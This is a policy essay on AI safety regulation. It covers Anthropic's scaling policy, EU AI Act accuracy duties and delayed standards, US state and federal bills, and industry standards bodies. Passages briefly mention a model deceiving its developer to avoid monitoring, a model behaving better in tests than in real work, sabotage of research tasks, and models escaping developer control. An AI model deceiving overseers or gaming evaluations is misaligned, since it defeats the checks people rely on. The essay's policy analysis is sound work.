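The old policy included a promise to pause but led to no pause in 29 months. Under the new policy, Anthropic delayed a model within ten months without citing a rule that required it. Amodei said the delay was not a response to a particular incident, and under version 3.4 a compulsory delay would have depended on what rivals were doing. The delay shows that a company can sometimes slow down a little without a binding promise, but the two policies can't be compared fairly because the evidence of danger was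 stronger by late 2026.

A pause may also cost less than companies fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, and Parekh puts the early rise at about 8%. But one day's trading doesn't show what a pause of several years would cost. Mowshowitz promised in the spring to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost, and a six-week pause with a rising share price probably doesn't meet that condition.

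### How far ahead a safeguard can be specified

Anthropic's change log makes it possible to see how long each part of the policy lasted.

| What Anthropic specified | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards | September 2023 | In force after 20 months, with two revisions on the way |
| Fixed tests and a sixfold buffer | September 2023 | Dropped after 13 months |
| Self-copying as a trigger for ASL-3 | September 2023 | Reduced to a prompt for more tests after 13 months |
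| ASL-4 safeguards | Left mostly blank in September 2023 | Replaced by recommendations for the industry after 29 months |
| A threshold for AI that speeds up research | October 2024 | Reworded four times, then met by forecast after 25 months |

The only safeguards that Anthropic specified early and then put into practice were those for the next level up, which it specified a little under two years ahead. They survived partly because the company rewrote them in 2024 to describe the protection it wanted instead of the exact methods. This is one success at one company, so two years shouldn't be treated as a general rule. The lead time probably mattered less than the fact that engineers could see a way to build better filters, while nobody had an affordable way to keep out government hackers.

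The precise tests became outdated fastest, which complicates the case for fixing the measure early and setting the threshold later. That order still makes sense for medication errors, because a missed drug interaction will be the same kind of mistake in five years, but it makes less sense for a general ability such as biological skill, where models soon pass the old tests.

Faster progress also shortens the warning that any fixed margin provides. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. At the doubled rate, it lasts less than five. Anthropic needed 20 months to go from writing the ASL-3 standard to applying it, so a developer that starts designing safeguards when the warning comes would be too late. The faster AI improves, the earlier developers have to start work on safeguards, even though the safeguards' final form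 is harder to predict.

For the hospital agent, this favours committing in stages. The supplier can commit years ahead to a limit on serious harm, to withholding any version that exceeds it, and to letting someone else judge the evidence. It should specify the safeguards for the next version or two, and start building them before the agent needs them.

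## Laws that set the duty first and the detailed standard later

A supplier that promises a safety goal now and leaves the safeguards for later can drop the goal when it becomes inconvenient, but a legislature can make the goal binding before it settles the details. The European Union did this in its AI Act, published in July 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, leaves most alone, and puts its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit and assisting in robotic surgery. The hospital's medication agent would probably be high-risk too, as a medical device.

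### A duty without a number

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently for as long as they are in use. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. Cybersecurity includes resisting attempts to corrupt the training data or to fool the system with crafted inputs. The requirement to perform consistently is close to what engineers call reliability.

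The Act fully supplies only one of the four parts that a usable requirement needs, the consequence. A company that breaks the high-risk rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small firms). The Act defines the threshold only as "appropriate". The supplier picks the measure and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 15 doesn't specify what counts as proof.

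Letting suppliers pick the measure can make their figures useless for comparison. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 10,000 orders wrong, and five of those errors are serious. One supplier counts every error and declares 99.5% accuracy, while a rival selling an identical agent counts only the serious errors and declares 99.95%. A hospital comparing their leaflets would think the second agent makes a tenth as many mistakes.

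Lawmakers still had good reasons to leave out a number. An error rate of one in a thousand might be excellent for marking exams and terrible for surgery, and Article 15 covers both. When software sorts job applications, people don't agree on which answers are right. The Act also requires companies to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the appropriate level should rise as the technology improves, without another vote. Article 15 therefore sets a requirement in advance that also scales, but somebody still has to work out the level for each kind of system.

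### Why the standards were late

Since 1985, EU lawmakers have set the goal and private standards bodies have written the technical detail at the Commission's request. If the EU publishes the result in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the law. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show for itself that it complies.

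The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the parliament's researchers keep up to date, records the delays in setting standards for high-risk AI. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest were still in development.

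The Commission made its request 14 months before the EU published the final Act, so the drafters started work on an unfinished law. They also need broad agreement among national delegations, and much of the expertise comes from employees of the companies concerned. Existing international AI standards were of limited help because they dealt mostly with how an organisation manages risks to itself, while the Act is about risks to patients, job applicants and other members of the public.

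Researchers also hadn't settled how to measure reliability. Rabanser and colleagues were still arguing in 2026 about how to define it for AI agents, and a committee can't standardise a test that researchers haven't worked out. The one standard that did appear is a process standard for quality management. It covers how a company organises its work, so a committee could write it without knowing what error rate is achievable.

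### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or similar support were ready. Even without that confirmation, the rules would start by December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Parliament and the member states dropped the confirmation condition and kept the two final dates. They adopted the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in mid-2026, weeks before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

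| Rule | Does it depend on a detailed standard? | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on eight practices, such as social scoring | No | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | A voluntary code fills the gap | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Yes | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Yes | August 2027 | August 2028 |
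| Ban on apps that make fake nude images of people | No | Added in 2026 | December 2026 |

Lawmakers could introduce the ban on fake-nude apps within months because an official can recognise such an app without a technical standard, but nobody can judge whether an AI system has an appropriate level of accuracy without one.

According to the European Parliament's summary, the official reasons for the delay were that standards were missing and that countries had been slow to set up national authorities to enforce the Act. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks welcomed the extra time, although they still had to disclose their use of chatbots to customers from August 2026.

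The missing standards didn't strictly require a delay. Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the Act lets the Commission write common specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. The EU's duties for general-purpose models also took effect in August 2025 without harmonised standards. The Commission hasn't requested any for those models and instead points developers to a code of practice, though following the code doesn't give them the presumption that they comply. This stopgap suits a few large developers with big legal departments. But a twenty-person firm that sells hiring software would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant and risk a fine if it guessed wrong, so the case for giving such firms more time was reasonable.

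Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the delay only gave the EU more time and did not change the Act's substance. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". People who want a stricter Act can make the same complaint, because unless somebody finishes the standards, companies will know no more in December 2027 than they do now about what "appropriate" means.

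In November 2025 more than a hundred civil society groups opposed the delay, urging the Commission to drop the wider package of digital reforms that included it. They saw the package as a retreat on fundamental rights. Software was already sorting job applications and scoring borrowers, and a delay would leave applicants and borrowers without the Act's protection for another 16 months. Delay also rewards companies that hadn't prepared and disadvantages those that had.

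Grandfathering strengthens the objection. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is mostly exempt until its supplier significantly changes the design, so each postponement adds to the stock of exempt systems. This matters less for AI than it did for medical devices, because suppliers replace their models often. But a supplier might hold back a better model to keep its exemption.

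Parliament and the member states may have been wrong to drop the Commission's condition. A fixed date is easier to plan around, but if the standards arrive in November 2027, companies will have only a few weeks to apply them. NHTSA's fixed dates for air brakes caused the same problem. Making the law wait for the standards, as the Commission proposed, would give companies that gain from delay a reason to slow the work, and some of the experts who write the standards work for such companies. The final dates in the proposal limited that risk.

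### Disclosure first in the American states

California first tried to mandate safety measures, then chose to require disclosure first. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess their models and put safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on firmer evidence.

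Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

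None of the three laws sets a maximum failure rate or any other level of performance. California requires a developer to describe how it deals with catastrophic risk and can penalise it for not following that description. This lets outsiders hold developers to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less, since modest goals are harder to violate. Illinois adds an auditor, who can check whether a developer kept its promises but has no state standard for judging whether they were adequate.

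The laws also concern disasters rather than everyday reliability. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California and New York count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm comes from a single incident. If a flaw in one model caused medication agents to kill one patient in each of 60 hospitals over a year, the death toll would exceed the threshold of 50 in California's law, but the deaths would be 60 separate incidents. Even 60 deaths in one night might not count, because the law covers only certain kinds of event, such as a model helping someone make weapons or escaping its developer's control.

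How a law defines an incident affects how quickly regulators learn about dangerous failures. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a June 2026 federal draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring. If one dangerous failure in 50 hurts somebody, a regulator who hears only about injuries will receive one report for every 50 failures. A rule that also covers harmless failures would warn regulators much sooner, but they would have many more reports to read.

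Disclosure laws don't need a technical standard, so states could pass them and bring them into force quickly. California's took effect about three months after it was signed. Disclosure laws can also supply the evidence for later performance rules, as Casper and colleagues recommend, if the reports cover the failures those rules would limit. Frontier safety reports mostly don't cover the hospital agent's failures, so a state that wanted to regulate medication errors in 2030 would learn little about them from three years of these reports.

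### The bills in Congress

The June draft was the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override several state laws on developers, including laws on frontier AI. In July the two representatives followed it with the FRONTIER Act, whose duties scaled with the developer's size.

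In *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the lowest tier covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to a forum analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, these developers would have to provide transparency and incident reports. A developer that had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a framework, register and undergo a yearly independent audit. Officials can check spending from company accounts on the first day, but spending is only a rough guide to danger. Leicht's objection to thresholds based on training compute applies to the lowest tier. Like the state laws, the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) limits catastrophic risk to a single incident that kills or seriously injures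 more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and two more ambitious proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service), and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the June draft.

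| Bill | When a model meets the main check | Who tests it | Binding federal safety standards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Evaluation, with power to block a dangerous model | Independent organisations | No |
| MONITOR | Before release, which needs approval | Independent organisations | Approval is compulsory |
| SAFE AI | Before release and before use inside the company | Government evaluators based in the company | Yes |

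Checking a model before internal use matters most for AI that speeds up AI research. Hashim and colleagues also point out that SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources that go into new models. These powers would be much like those in Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, though the bill leaves the level of the cap to be set later.

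Almost immediately after SAFE passed, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, a month before the last of Europe's high-risk rules. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so it would grow 27-fold in 18 months (9 × 3). At double that rate, it would grow 729-fold. The standards would therefore have to work for models well beyond those that existed when Congress voted.

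The delay exists because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and decide what a safe model is. An official needs only to believe that a model is dangerous to issue an emergency order. Such an order can stop an obvious threat, but it gives developers little idea of what to build before the standard is set. Officials may also hesitate to halt a profitable product when they have no agreed test to support their judgment.

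*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a floor for state law that can adapt as the technology changes. Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, wants companies to show "they've done their homework" before wide use. One SAFE provision might also cover ordinary reliability, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. These might include an agent giving a patient the wrong drug. A court would look at what happened to that patient, so the law would not have to set an error rate in advance.

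#### Duties that run ahead of the tests

In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A White House group called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that no independent private market for such checks exists yet, so the government should do them first and gradually hand them over to private firms it has approved. If the advocacy group is right, many developers will meet the December deadline by hiring auditors who haven't yet settled what to check.

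OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law has a similar problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the blueprint leaves out the first steps needed to carry out its duties. Its evaluations, audits and comparable reports all rely on methods that nobody has developed yet. The order in which the work is done therefore matters as much as the date in the law. A government that starts paying for test methods only when the duty takes effect will be too late, as the EU found with its standards.

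### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei published a five-part outline for a federal law. It covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build still better ones. Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

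One proposed speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build stronger ones. Unlike the duty in Article 15, this one has a number from the start, and an inspector could use the company's computer logs to check that it waited. Lawmakers would still need to define which models count and which research is off limits, but they wouldn't have to say how reliable a model must be.

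The usefulness of the wait depends on the tests that evaluators run during it. Suppose they give a new model 10,000 research tasks and find no sabotage. By the rule of three, they can say with 95% confidence that it sabotages fewer than three tasks in 10,000. If the company then gives it a million tasks, that result still allows for up to 300 acts of sabotage. A model that recognises the tests might also behave better in them than in real work. Without a standard that the results must meet, the company may resume on day 91 whatever the evaluators found.

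Anthropic has a stake in the rules it proposes. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. He also feared that passing a weak law would use up the chance to pass a strong one. The November principles are only an outline, so it is too early to know whether Anthropic would support bill text that enforced them.

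### Who should write the detail

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to write some of the detailed standards themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan an AI safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The three companies have the knowledge to write a standard because they have run more tests on frontier models than any government. Three companies that want a standard can also agree on one faster than dozens of national delegations can. Aviation authorities also rely on industry to help write DO-178.

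But regulators also help write DO-178, and an aircraft can't carry passengers until an authority accepts the evidence for it. In Europe, the Commission decides whether to publish a standard in the Official Journal. A body without government oversight has no such check. Its members could adopt whatever tests their models already pass, or tests that smaller rivals can't afford. They could also loosen the tests when competition gets tougher, as some of their own frameworks already allow in clauses about rivals.

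In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. The coalition also called for compulsory independent audits and argued that companies haven't been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. If that is true, a company-run standards body would lack the trust it needs, and outsiders couldn't tell whether its standards covered the worst failures.

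The coalition's position is stronger on who should approve a standard than on who should draft it. Few governments employ enough people who have tested frontier models, and the EU's experience shows how long drafting can take. But companies shouldn't decide how many patients may be harmed when they profit from the decision. A sensible division would let the industry body draft test methods while a public authority sets the threshold and can reject the draft.

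### What a duty achieves before its standard exists

The AI Act did prompt preparation. The Commission requested standards, companies began to list their high-risk systems, and member states had to name authorities and set up sandboxes. International bodies were already writing AI standards before the Act, so some of this work would have happened anyway, but probably with less attention to the people AI systems affect. The preparation was also uneven, since the lack of national authorities was one of the reasons for the delay.

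Companies prepare only if they expect the date to hold. Suppose, using invented figures, that the supplier of the hospital agent can comply now for €10 million by guessing what the standard will require. If it waits and the date holds, it pays €16 million for rushed work and lost sales. If it waits and lawmakers postpone the rule, it pays €7 million later, because the finished standard shows which work it can skip. If the probability of postponement is *q*, waiting costs an average of 16 − 9*q* million euros, which is less than €10 million when *q* is above two-thirds.

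A supplier that puts the chance of a postponement at 30% expects waiting to cost €13.3 million, so it prepares now. After one postponement, it may put the chance of another at 70%. It then expects waiting to cost €9.7 million, so it waits. If enough suppliers do the same, few are ready when the new date comes, which gives them a good argument for postponing it again. A finished standard would break this cycle because the supplier could comply straight away for €7 million, and waiting could never cost less than that.

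Lawmakers could also write a default requirement into the law that applies until the standard is ready. For the hospital agent, the default might be that a pharmacist checks every order unless the supplier has completed 30,000 silent orders without a serious error, as the regulator defines it. Suppliers who found this too strict would have a reason to help finish the standard instead of delaying it. But if a careful supplier can't afford to meet the default, lawmakers will postpone the default too.
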